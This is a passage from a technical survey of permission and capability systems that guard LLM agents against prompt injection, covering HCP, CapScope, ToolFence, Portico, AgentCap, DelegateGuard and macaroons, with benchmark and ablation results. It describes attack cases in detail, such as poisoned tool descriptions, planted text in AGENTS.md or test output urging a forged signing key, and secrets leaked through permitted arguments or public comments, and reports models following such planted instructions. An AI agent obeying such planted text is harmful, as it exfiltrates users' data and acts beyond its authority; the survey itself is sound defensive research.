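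HCP refuses a call that has no grant, even if a human has approved it. A sensitive call that has a grant still waits for human approval. Liu groups the relevant attacks under "approval fatigue". A user who sees many prompts may confirm one without reading it, and a broad approval may cover actions the user never considered.

Because Dana is the principal, her click could count as permission if the prompt showed her the operation, the order and the amount, and the system recorded her answer as a new grant with those limits. The refusal makes sense where the system records only that somebody pressed a button, since the person at the screen may not be entitled to give that permission.

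### The benchmark

The first version of the benchmark, from June 2026, has ten attack cases, two in each of five classes:

- **Tool poisoning:** hidden instructions in a tool's description ask the agent to send out a secret.
- **Confused deputy:** Bob tries to read Alice's resource through authority that the server holds.
- **Excessive permission:** the agent uses a broad approval to write a file or send a message without a grant.
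- **Data movement:** personal data goes to a tool that should not receive it, or one principal moves another's data.
- **Protocol state:** a client skips the opening handshake or uses the wrong protocol version.

Liu ran each case on HCP and two other systems. One is a naive baseline that connects the agent to its tools and accepts broad approval as authorisation. The other adds common precautions: warnings about suspicious tool descriptions, a prompt for every call, identity fields and session checks.

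HCP blocked all ten attacks, all of which succeeded against the naive baseline. Six also succeeded against the system with common precautions, which stopped only the confused-deputy and protocol-state attacks. That system issued a warning in the poisoning cases but did not block the attacks.

These cases use mock tools and scripted actions, and Liu designed each one to violate a particular rule that HCP enforces. A perfect score was therefore likely, and it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in practice. The protocol-state cases are also partly out of date, because they partly test a handshake that the July revision of MCP removed, although clients still have to state a protocol version.

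The revised version has 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. It adds a fairer baseline, an access-control list (ACL) divided between a gateway and the servers, which enforces the same eight rules with the same grants. HCP and the ACL both blocked every attack and completed every workflow. The protection therefore comes from the checks and doesn't require one central runtime, so a team that already has a gateway could add the checks there. HCP added 0.13 milliseconds per workflow outside the MCP calls, and it retained 7.7 MB over a thousand workflows, compared with 0.7 MB for the ACL.

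### Removing the grant check

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out which results depend on it. In the June version, Liu worked through the ten attacks with one of HCP's checks disabled at a time.

| Disabled check | Attacks that get through, out of ten |
|---|---:|
| Grant matching | 6 |
| Human approval | 2 |
| Ownership of a data handle | 1 |
| Whether the target accepts this class of data | 1 |
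| Opening handshake | 2 |
| Protocol version | 2 |
| Logging of refusals | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than ten because some attacks succeed when either of two checks is removed. Without the log, HCP still blocked all ten attacks but had no evidence of the refusals.

HCP's refusal reasons suggest which six attacks depend on the grant. It refused the two poisoning cases for insufficient scope, the two confused-deputy cases because the resource didn't match, and the two excessive-permission cases because there was no grant. So the check stops a tool's description from creating permission, one principal's grant from reaching another's data, and approval from taking the place of a grant. The other four attacks involve data movement or protocol state, which HCP checks separately.

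Liu also ran a test harness that bypassed the check, and a call to send data outside the system went through with approval but without a grant. This is more direct evidence than the table, because the harness carried out the action, while the table comes from the benchmark's recorded outcomes.

For the revised version, Liu removed checks from the source code itself in 16 separate ablations. Removing grant matching let six more attacks succeed, but all 25 legitimate workflows still finished. A developer who tested only legitimate work would therefore not have noticed that the check was missing.

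A grant predicate that accepts every request has the same effect as no check. The ablation shows that HCP's predicate refuses at least one request, so it is not of this kind. A proof can establish this with a rejection lemma, which shows that a particular bad request fails the predicate.

Six attacks are a small sample of the requests a predicate should refuse, and if all six lacked a grant from the start, they would not reveal a missing expiry check.

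### Live models and the cost of exact grants

Liu also tested the systems with live models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work and encounter text planted to redirect them. DeepSeek's model achieved the attacker's goal in four sessions when nothing checked its calls. HCP and the access list both refused every call directed at the attacker's goal. With so few successful attacks, the difference in outcomes is not statistically significant.

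The grants in this test came from the benchmark's reference solutions, so whoever wrote them already knew the correct actions. Even so, the two systems refused 40 calls that had nothing to do with an attack. A follow-up with three other models and 24 new tasks gives a clearer measure of how the checks affect task completion. Without planted text, the agents completed 68 of 69 scored sessions when nothing checked their calls, 60 of 68 with the access list and 59 of 67 with HCP. The follow-up provides little evidence about protection, because the agents never achieved the attacker's goal even with no checks in place.

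Looser matching would not have recovered the lost work. Across both studies, the two systems refused 241 writes, and 219 of these differed in substance from every reference action that used the same tool, for example in the date or the object they changed. Liu tried accepting other date formats, alternative city names and differences in capitalisation, but none of these rules admitted any of the refused writes. Some refused writes may still have been reasonable, since a reference solution doesn't list every acceptable way to do the task.

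A rule that approved everything would have admitted every refused write. Liu replayed 655 recorded runs under such a rule, and 110 of them contained a refused write to approve. Carrying out the first such write achieved the attacker's goal in four of those runs. The number is small, but it supports the decision not to let approval override a missing grant, at least where the person approving doesn't look closely.

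HCP is a prototype. It keeps its grants and logs in memory, so they disappear when the program stops, and it doesn't isolate tools from the rest of the machine or verify who wrote them. Liu expects a real deployment to need both HCP and OAuth, which protects the tokens and the connection.

### A secret inside an ordinary argument

The most serious limit is that the grant check can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. Suppose an agent may read a customer file and send messages to a supplier. Planted text leads it to read a password from the file and send it to the supplier. Each call has a matching grant, so the check allows both. The sending tool receives the password as an ordinary string, and nothing in the call shows that it came from the customer file.

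Liu tested grants for individual calls on two unmodified MCP servers, ChainCaps and Playwright, which controls a web browser. Across 132 test conditions, the grants blocked unauthorised writes but could not stop a call from passing a secret to a permitted destination as an ordinary argument.

One remedy restricted a whole session according to the sources it had used. This blocked the copied secret, but also unrelated actions. For example, a support agent that had read one confidential file might then be unable to send a harmless delivery update.

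The other remedy was to keep the secret out of the model's text. The runtime gives the agent a handle to the data, and the agent requests that the runtime move the data from one tool to another. The runtime therefore has a record of where the data came from, and can check who owns the handle and whether the destination may receive that class of data. In Liu's tests, this blocked leaks through handles and left unrelated workflows intact. It works for data the agent only has to pass on, but an agent that must read a customer's complaint to answer it will have the text in its input and can copy it into any argument it is allowed to write.

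## Two designs for coding agents: limits on arguments and permissions that close

A coding agent reads a project's files, runs commands and edits source code, often with all the permissions of the developer who started it. It has only a few, very general tools, such as one that can write any file and another that can run any command. A grant that names only the tool therefore limits very little, because a call's effect depends almost entirely on its arguments.

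Two research systems from 2026 address different parts of this problem. CapScope gives every permission a test that checks the arguments. Portico withdraws a permission when the step that needed it ends.

### CapScope: an effect and a test on the arguments

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, define a capability as a pair, Cap[*e*, *φ*]. Here *e* is an effect (Read, Write or Exec, which means running a command), and *φ* is a function that takes the arguments of a call and returns true or false. A capability covers a call of tool *t* with arguments *a* when the tool has the right effect and the arguments pass the test:

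covers(Cap[*e*, *φ*], (*t*, *a*)) ⇔ effect(*t*) = *e* ∧ *φ*(*a*)

The host program keeps these capabilities in a separate table for each agent, outside the model's text. The model still refers to files by name, as Tymshare's compiler did, and the host looks up whether that agent may use the name.

Suppose an agent may write only inside the directory `src`. Its capability is Cap[Write, within(canon(*p*), `src/`)]. The function `canon` resolves the path *p* to its actual location, and `within` checks that this location is `src` or below it.

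| Path in the request | Where it leads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `src/parser.py` | The same file | Allowed |
| `src/auth/keys.py` | The same file | Allowed |
| `src/../.env` | `.env`, outside `src` | Refused |
| `src-old/parser.py` | The same file, in another directory | Refused |
| `src/notes.txt`, a link to a file elsewhere | A file outside `src` | Refused |

The host splits a compound command into parts. Each part must begin with a permitted command unless it only reads or navigates. Permission to run `pytest`, which runs a Python project's tests, therefore does not extend to `pytest && curl`, which would then contact another server.

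The test on commands ignores redirections, which send a command's output into a file, so a permitted command could overwrite source code. It also doesn't check the code in the project's tests, which `pytest` runs. Bouras and colleagues leave both problems to a separate sandbox.

### How CapScope creates and narrows permissions

Before the agent opens any file, CapScope gives a language model the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction, turns it into capabilities and fixes them as the upper limit for the whole task. Text the agent reads later cannot raise this limit. CapScope can also ask the user to approve one more capability during the task, though Bouras and colleagues switched this off in their experiments.

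The main agent, called the orchestrator, can start sub-agents to do parts of the work. It proposes permissions for each one, and the host keeps only the proposals that are no wider than a capability under the ceiling. "No wider" means that both capabilities have the same effect and that the new test accepts nothing the old one refuses:

Cap[*e*, *φ′*] ≼ Cap[*e*, *φ*] ⇔ for every *a*, *φ′*(*a*) ⇒ *φ*(*a*)

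The orchestrator can therefore narrow write access from `src` to `src/parser.py`, but not the reverse. The host stores tests as path prefixes and lists of commands, so it can compare them without trying every possible argument.

A sub-agent that delegates further can grant only permissions it holds itself. The orchestrator, however, can grant any permission under the task's ceiling, including ones it lacks. For example, an orchestrator that may only read files can let another agent edit the code to fix a bug.

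OpenCode, an existing coding agent, has a looser rule. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenCode's sub-agents inherit only their parent's prohibitions. A sub-agent could therefore have a permission that its parent lacks, as long as no rule explicitly denies the parent that permission.

When an agent makes a call, CapScope searches that agent's table for a capability that covers it. If it finds none, it blocks the call and returns the reason to the model. In an example from Bouras and colleagues, a developer asks for failing login tests to be fixed. The ceiling allows the agents to read the project, write in `src` and run two checking programs. The orchestrator starts a runner, which may read the tests and run `pytest`, and a patcher, which may write in `src`.

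An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking message. In it, the attacker claims that the signing key has changed and asks the agent to write a new one into `src/auth/keys.py`. Anyone who knows the new key can forge login tokens. The runner reads the message and tries to make the edit. A single policy for the whole task would allow this, because the repair needs write access to `src`. CapScope blocks the edit because the runner has no Write capability. The patcher has one, so it could still make the edit if the orchestrator passed the instruction on.

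### A test that accepts everything

If the test *φ* returns true for every argument, the capability covers every call for which effect(*t*) = *e*, so Cap[Write, true] permits a write to any file. A path prefix that names the root of the file system has the same result. An agent with either capability still cannot run commands unless it also has an Exec capability.

The narrowing rule doesn't catch this mistake, because every test implies one that is always true. A sub-agent can therefore receive any Write capability from such a ceiling, including an unlimited one. An attacker's write to `.env` would still satisfy CapScope's general guarantee that every action the host carries out is covered by a capability that goes back to a trusted source.

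A rejection lemma would expose the problem. One can prove that the capability limited to `src` doesn't cover a write to `.env`, but the same claim is false for Cap[Write, true].

### The CapScope experiments

Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing set of tests. An orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier worked on each repair, all using the model qwen3.5-flash. The planted instruction asked for an ordinary-looking action that the repair didn't need, such as running one of the project's utilities. It appeared in one of five places: the README, a file of agent instructions called `AGENTS.md`, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. Each condition had 75 runs, three for each combination of project and place.

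| Permissions | Attacks that took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list hardly helped, since the planted actions were normal project work that no list of familiar dangers would include. The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both conditions derived their limits from the task before any agent read the planted text, but only CapScope gave each agent different permissions. The model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so most of the protection came from refusing calls.

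All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`. Bouras and colleagues attribute such failures either to grants that were wider than the subtask required or to planted text that influenced which permissions the orchestrator requested, and in both cases the ceiling allowed the action.

CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction left out the write access that the repair needed. In two others, the runner proposed the correct edit but the work never reached an agent that could make it. The last three ran out of time, although their tests were passing at the end.

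The mean time more than doubled compared with no limits, partly because five runs reached the 15-minute timeout. The median was 208 seconds. Agents often retried refused calls, which added model turns. These results come from one model and five small repairs, and larger changes to a codebase would probably make the initial prediction harder.

### ToolFence: where an argument came from

CapScope checks whether a value lies within a permitted range, whereas *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) checks where the value came from. A language model given only the user's request and vetted tool descriptions assigns each parameter a permitted source. The value must match the request or a trusted record, or come from a named tool's output. If the value isn't sensitive, the model can instead let the agent choose it freely. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the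 payee must come from reading that file. An email that names another account cannot change the payee, but a false payee planted in the bill would pass the check. ToolFence also limits how many times the agent can use a permission.

If the initial plan omitted a tool that the task needs, a separate model decides whether to grant access. The prompt that Li and colleagues publish for this decision contains the user's request, the tool's description and effect, and the type of source for each parameter. It omits the values in the proposed call and the documents the agent has read. The model can therefore refuse a payment whose recipient the agent invented, but it can't detect a suspicious account number. Ordinary code compares the values with their permitted sources before the call runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues write that the model receives the "exact bindings", which doesn't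 match this prompt.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a sample of 200 cases, it took 1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent. On another benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the checks on sources raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. These checks cannot help when the user's own request contains the attacker's account. In a separate test, ToolFence accepted five of 285 unauthorised proposals. All five came from a task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

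### Portico: a permission that outlives its step

CapScope's permissions last until the agent's session ends, even if the agent needed them for only a few minutes. The title of *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) refers to permissions that remain usable after their purpose has ended. The paper's system, Portico, closes such permissions when a specified event occurs.

His main example is a task that passes a timeout setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`. A contract, written before the task begins, gives the agent the API file, its test and the command that runs the test. It also lets the agent request the serialization file, but forbids `notes/packaging.md`. The agent goes through these steps:

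| Agent's action or event | Portico's response |
|---|---|
| Tries to read the packaging notes | Refuses, because no rule permits it |
| Requests access to the serialization file | Issues a grant and offers new handles from the next turn |
| Edits the file through a handle | Allows the edit |
| The tests pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles |
| Tries to edit the file through the old handle | Refuses, because the handle is stale |

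A handle is an identifier such as `g0001:r1` that Portico looks up in its own records. Each handle is tied to a task, a file, an operation and the period when the grant is open. After the grant closes, the file's name may remain in the model's text, but neither the name nor the old handle gives access.

To use the file again, the agent needs a new grant and a new handle. Portico issues them only after a new trusted event, such as the start of another phase of work or a person's approval. Without this rule, the agent could reopen a closed permission just by asking.

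Portico also allows only three kinds of event to close a grant: the result of tests that it launched itself, a change of phase reported by the software that runs the workflow, or an authenticated withdrawal by a person. The model cannot close a grant by writing that a subgoal is complete.

### Two properties of Portico and their dependence on the contract

Santos-Grueiro states four guarantees, two of which concern the growth and closure of permissions:

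- **Grant soundness:** if the agent gains a capability that it did not have at the start, the log contains a grant that covers it, and a rule in the contract matched when Portico issued that grant.
- **Closure before reuse:** if an observable event meets a grant's closing condition, Portico removes the grant, and every capability that depends on it alone, before considering the agent's next call.

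He argues for them by induction. At the start, the agent has only the capabilities in the contract. At each later call, Portico first processes any closing events, then works out which capabilities remain. Only a grant can add to them, so if the properties held before the call, they hold after it.

The argument depends on every action going through Portico and on Portico correctly identifying which files each call will affect. It also depends on Portico handling requests one at a time. If several run at once, Portico must check the handle again immediately before each action takes effect.

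A contract can satisfy both properties without being sensible. If a rule matched every request, every expansion would still have a matching grant. If the closing event could never occur, closure before reuse would hold because there would be no closures to check. Santos-Grueiro tested a related mistake by adding a rule that let the agent request the packaging notes, and the violation he expected occurred.

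### The Portico experiments

The main experiments ran Qwen3-Coder 30B on 68 constructed coding scenarios, five times each under every condition. One set of 17 offered the agent files or actions that its contract forbade. Another set of 37 included many tasks that needed access beyond the initial permissions.

| Permissions | Runs with a forbidden action, first set | Tasks completed, second set | Runs that stayed in scope, second set |
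|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full access | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Fixed list of permitted tools | 82% | 97% | 92% |
| General sandbox | 86% | 97% | 91% |
| Portico without further grants | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| Portico with grants and closure | 0% | 87% | 100% |

The same contract determined what Portico blocked and what counted as a violation, so its zero violation counts mainly confirm that it enforced the contract. The rise from 21% to 87% is more informative because it shows how much work the temporary grants made possible.

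To test closure separately, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same grants at the same time but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file, Portico refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases, planted text told the model to use an old handle to write a file, change version-control data or contact a server. None of these actions succeeded under Portico, and all six succeeded without closure. He designed the cases to provoke reuse, so they confirm that closure works but don't show how often agents would try to reuse old handles in practice.

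Portico also removes closed handles from the list of options the model sees. This seems to matter less than refusing calls that use them. A version that checked calls in the same way but kept showing the model a broad range of options also blocked all six stale actions. It had more refused proposals than Portico in one set of runs (84 against 67) and fewer in another (39 against 48).

On 14 tasks in real Python projects, including Flask and Requests, all six conditions completed every task without a forbidden action. These runs show that Portico can work with real code, but not that it made the agent safer there. Across 42 further combinations of task and model setup, Portico completed 31, while the version without closure completed all 42. Some contracts closed too early or gave the agent no way to regain access, and some models didn't request a new grant. Each grant adds one model turn,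 because the handle becomes available only on the next turn. The paper gives no running times.

### Expiry by event and expiry by clock

A grant that expires after a fixed time may end too late or too early for its task. If Portico's grant for the serialization file lasted 30 minutes and the tests passed after five, an attacker could use planted text to exploit the grant for another 25. If the tests took 40 minutes, the grant would expire before the agent could fix any failures. Surapani and colleagues describe both problems, and add that renewing an expired token doesn't re-establish what the permission was for.

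In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how much unnecessary permission remains at each step. For example, an agent might read a file, change a setting and send a message, with a separate permission for each step. If it receives all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it has two unnecessary ones at every step, or six in total across the three steps. Three of the six are permissions it received too early, and three are left over from earlier steps. Granting each permission only when the agent first needs it removes the early ones, but removing the leftover ones requires withdrawing each permission after its step.

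In a small test with the model Qwen2 7B, an agent had to read, draft, send and archive an email. After it sent the message, it received a false delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs in which the agent kept its permission to send, and in none of the three in which that permission ended with the sending step. The agent completed the required steps in every run. Yu and colleagues gave their system the correct permissions for each step in advance, whereas a real system would have to work them out, so this is the best result that closing permissions could achieve.

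An event that should close a grant may never arrive. If the software that reports the end of each phase crashes while Portico and the agent keep running, the serialization grant stays open as long as the tests fail, and the agent could prolong it by leaving them broken. None of the closing events that Santos-Grueiro lists is a deadline. A 30-minute limit would close the grant without a message from anyone. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) makes the same case for credentials that expire quickly or need regular renewal, which limit how long permission lasts after the program that controls it is lost.

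A long task can use capabilities with short time limits if they are renewed while it runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every capability a time limit and has a controller renew it at intervals, with a record of each renewal. A sub-agent's capability cannot outlast its parent's.

Agents can also make many calls before a short-lived token expires. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports Parakhin's analysis, in which the number of unauthorised operations after permission is withdrawn grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. At ten calls a second, a token that remains valid for 30 seconds allows 300 more calls. If the system instead requires a fresh check after every five uses, the agent can make at most five unauthorised calls, however fast it works.

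A grant can end at an event, at a deadline or after a set number of uses, whichever comes first. Dana's refund grant could close when the customer's complaint is resolved, at 15:00 or after one refund. Resolving the complaint would normally end the grant, and the deadline would end it if nobody marks the complaint as resolved. The deadline should allow enough time for the work because, as Surapani and colleagues warn, frequent renewal requests add to approval fatigue.

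## AgentCap and DelegateGuard: naming the holder and passing permission on

CapScope and Portico keep permissions in the host's own records. When agents share work, a permission also has to pass from one agent to another. If Dana's agent A hands the refund on order 1042 to agent B, the enforcement point has to check that A was entitled to pass on its permission and that B's limits are no wider than A's.

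AgentCap and DelegateGuard are two research prototypes from late 2026 that name the holder of each permission and compare every delegated permission with its parent. AgentCap puts the permission in a signed token, while DelegateGuard keeps it in a table and gives the agent an identifier for it.

### The fields of an AgentCap token

In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for a proposed tool call. A separate program, the gateway in front of the tools, checks the token before it forwards the call.

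Their banking policy has a capability called `send_money`, whose tokens last 30 seconds and allow one call. Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent at 14:20 to pay City Power 120 euros. The token would contain these 13 fields:

| Field | Value in this example | What the gateway compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Token identifier | `t-81` | The record of revoked tokens |
| Agent | Payment agent | The agent presenting the token |
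| Action | Write | The action in the call |
| Resource | `bank_account/transfers` | The resource in the call |
| Declared intent | `pay_bill` | |
| Session | `s-12` | The session of the call |
| Trust score at issue | 0.80 | |
| Time of issue | 14:20:00 | |
| Expiry | 14:20:30 | The current time |
| Initial call budget | 1 | The number of calls already made |
| Prerequisites | `get_balance` | |
| Groups for forbidden combinations | `financial_write` | |
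| Audit record | `log-5530` | |

The policy engine signs all 13 fields, so the gateway can detect a change to any of them without contacting the engine. The gateway still has to look up whether the token has been revoked and whether the agent has already used its only call, because both can change after the engine signs the token. It also has to establish which agent is presenting the token, because the token is bound to its holder, unlike the tokens stolen from Drift.

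None of the fields records the payee or the amount. The policy engine checks the payee before it issues the token, but the gateway's listed checks cover only the action and the resource. The design therefore relies on the wrapper around the agent's tools to send the same arguments that the engine approved. Coetzee's transaction tokens fix this by including a digest of the arguments.

### One payment through every check

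The agent proposes `send_money(recipient="City Power", amount=120)` and declares the intent `pay_bill`. The policy engine issues a token only if the request meets all seven conditions:

1. **The agent is not in a sandbox.** AgentCap isolates agents after repeated suspicious behaviour, and this one has a clean record.
2. **The capability exists.** `send_money` is in the policy's catalogue.
3. **The payee has trusted support.** The customer named City Power. If the name had appeared only in a transaction record that an attacker could write, the engine would refuse.
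4. **The policy permits the intent.** `pay_bill` is on the list for this capability. The model chooses the intent itself, so a misled agent can also declare `pay_bill`.
5. **The trust score is high enough.** The policy requires at least 0.8.
6. **The agent holds the prerequisites.** It has a valid `get_balance` token from the same session.
7. **The token creates no forbidden combination.** The agent holds nothing that the policy forbids alongside a financial write.

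The gateway then makes the comparisons in the table and forwards the payment. If the agent tries to pay again at 14:20:10, the signature is still valid and the expiry time has not passed, but the budget is used up.

The fifth condition could let an attacker who cannot redirect a payment still stop payments by getting the agent to attempt one forbidden call. By default, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. Each refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, while a normal outcome raises it by only one hundredth of its distance from 1. One refused call therefore lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent needs 79 normal outcomes before it can use `send_money` again. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 trust settings and report that the legitimate request in each trial still succeeded, but they do not give that request's trust threshold.

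### A chain of three agents

An agent can delegate an AgentCap token to another agent in the same session if the policy has a rule for those two types of agent. For action *a*, resource *r*, call budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child's token must satisfy:

child ⊑ parent ⇔ *a′* = *a* ∧ *r′* = *r* ∧ *b′* ≤ *b* ∧ *e′* ≤ *e* ∧ *d′* < *d*

Suppose a supervisor passes refund work to a worker, which passes some of it to a helper:

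| Agent | Action | Resource | Calls | Expiry | Remaining depth |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Supervisor | Write | `orders/refunds` | 10 | 15:00 | 2 |
| Worker | Write | `orders/refunds` | 4 | 14:45 | 1 |
| Helper | Write | `orders/refunds` | 3 | 14:30 | 0 |

The worker could not have given the helper five calls, because it has only four itself, even though the supervisor has ten. The helper cannot delegate further, because the next token would need a depth below zero. Each delegating agent signs the token it passes on. When the helper makes a call, the gateway works back through the chain, checking the signature, limits and revocation status at each step, and finally checks the policy engine's signature on the supervisor's token.

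The rule requires the resource to stay the same, so the supervisor cannot give the worker permission to issue refunds on order 1042 alone. Anyone who wants that limit has to define a narrower capability in the policy beforehand. CapScope has no such restriction.

The rule also compares each child only with its parent. As written, it would let the supervisor give three workers ten calls each, 30 in total, because no single worker's budget is larger than the supervisor's.

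### How AgentCap performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested two OpenAI models on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. Both benchmarks use simulated tools.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, no protection | Successful attacks, AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, no protection | User tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
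|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

Each condition was run once, so the figures have no error estimate. The policies were written from the tool definitions and descriptions of the users' tasks, then frozen before the tests. The InjecAgent policy was also based on the benchmark's record of which tool each task legitimately needs, which a real deployment would not have.

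Some of GPT-4o's remaining failures exposed gaps in the policies, such as an argument that no rule protected or an untrusted field without a label. Others needed no tool call, because the attacker only wanted the model to write certain text. The zeros for GPT-5.4 therefore don't show that the policies were complete.

In separate scripted scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated permission or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds.

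AgentCap also analyses a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, the analyser found that no agent could obtain `delete_customer`, because the rules on prerequisites and forbidden combinations contradicted each other. Tests of legitimate work would also expose this mistake, though they would not expose a grant predicate that accepts everything.

### DelegateGuard: purposes, labels and destinations

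*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on where data goes. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a worker. Someone has planted a clause in the contract with instructions to send its restrictive terms to an outside web address.

A DelegateGuard grant has seven parts, ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩:

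- *h* is the holder.
- *p* is the purpose, such as `contract.summarize`.
- *L* is the set of labels for the data that the holder may move, such as `contract.confidential`.
- *O* is the set of operations.
- *S* is the set of sinks, the destinations that data may reach.
- *d* is the remaining delegation depth.
- *r* is a bit that records whether somebody has revoked the grant.

A program called the adapter creates the first grant from the user's task. Before each action *x*, a monitor outside the model checks the capability *c* that the agent presents:

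allowed(*x*, *c*) ⇔ holder(*c*) = actor(*x*) ∧ purpose(*x*) ≼ purpose(*c*) ∧ operation(*x*) ∈ *O*(*c*) ∧ labels(*x*) ⊆ *L*(*c*) ∧ sink(*x*) ∈ *S*(*c*) ∧ active(*c*)

The last condition requires that nobody has revoked *c* or any capability it came from. The formatting worker may transform the confidential text and send it to the user, but the outside address is not one of its sinks, so the monitor blocks the planted request.

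Unlike AgentCap, DelegateGuard lets a parent narrow what a child may reach. The child's labels, operations and sinks must each be a subset of the parent's, its purpose must fall within the parent's, and its depth must be smaller.

The prototype has no expiry. Tran-Truong and colleagues suggest that deployments add one, but without it a grant lasts until somebody revokes it.

### What the purpose test accepts

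A purpose falls within another if the two strings are identical or if the longer one continues the shorter one after a slash. For a grant with the purpose `contract.summarize`, the test gives these results:

| Declared purpose | Result |
|---|---|
| `contract.summarize` | Accepted |
| `contract.summarize/format` | Accepted |
| `contract.summarize/send-to-competitor` | Accepted |
| `contract.summarizer` | Refused, because no slash follows the granted purpose |
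| `contract.format` | Refused, even if formatting is part of the summary |

The test compares only the spelling of purposes, and the agent declares its own purpose, so a misled agent can keep declaring the approved one while doing something unrelated. Tran-Truong and colleagues reply that an invented purpose gains nothing, because the labels and sinks still limit the action. This is a fair defence, but it means that those other limits provide most of the protection.

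The label condition can fail in a similar way. The empty set is a subset of every set, so an action that declares no labels always meets the condition. To prevent this, the programs that fetch the data assign the labels. But in one set of tests, Tran-Truong and colleagues let an attacking agent declare its own labels to see what would happen if it dropped them.

### How DelegateGuard performed

The basic benchmark has 45 attacks, one for each combination of five office workflows, three places for planted text and three kinds of violation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed 45 matching legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that any code that correctly implements the predicate would get this result, because each attack used an unlisted sink, widened a grant or acted under a revoked one. They also ran the check on 517,401 messages from the public Enron email archive,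 but this tested only scale, because the monitor reads labels and not the messages.

Tests on two small open models suggest that such a check is needed. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. The models wrote their proposals as structured text, and no real tools ran.

A harder test let Qwen2.5-7B exchange messages with other agents and try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without limits. With DelegateGuard, data leaked in nine, and all 45 legitimate runs completed. All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent was allowed to post public comments and could put a secret in one. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any monitor that ignores content has this weakness, because it makes the same decision about a harmless comment and one that contains the secret.

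A filter that blocked every message containing the secret prevented all leaks in 26 scripted attacks, but also refused four of five legitimate actions. With a plain list of permitted sinks, the secret leaked in three of the attacks, the same number as with DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard also refused the actions in ten further cases, all of which the list allowed. In five of these, a worker acted after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five, a worker sent the wrong data to a permitted sink.

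The adapter's first grant matters more than any of this. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to that grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded, even though the monitor was working correctly. The monitor refused the other 15 because they relied on revoked grants.

### Macaroons: restrictions that later holders cannot remove

Both systems take the idea of attenuation partly from macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) proposed for web services in *Macaroons*. A macaroon is a bearer token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Someone who has the code cannot work out the key from it.

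Suppose the payment service has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with the identifier *id*. The supervisor adds a caveat and gives the result to a worker, which adds another for a helper:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "order = 1042")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "amount ≤ 20")

The helper receives *id*, the two caveats and *s*₂, but neither *s*₀ nor *s*₁. When the helper requests a refund, the service starts from *K*, recomputes the codes in order and compares the last one with *s*₂. It then checks that the request meets every caveat.

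If the helper deletes the 20-euro limit, it has to present *s*₁, which it cannot compute from *s*₂. If it changes the limit to 200, the service computes a different final code and refuses the request. The helper can add "amount ≤ 500", but this has no effect because the request must still meet the earlier caveat.

In this scheme, adding a condition can never widen a permission, so nobody has to compare the child's scope with the parent's. A holder can also narrow the resource, as the supervisor does here by adding the order number. The protection fails if the helper finds the worker's macaroon in a log, since that copy contains *s*₁ and lacks the limit on the amount.

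Birgisson and colleagues trace such chained codes back to the Amoeba operating system. They acknowledge that only the service with the secret key can verify a macaroon, which is a clear disadvantage compared with public-key signatures. A holder can limit who can use a macaroon by adding a caveat that requires a particular network address, or fresh proof from another service that a certain user is logged in.

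### What revoking a parent does to its children

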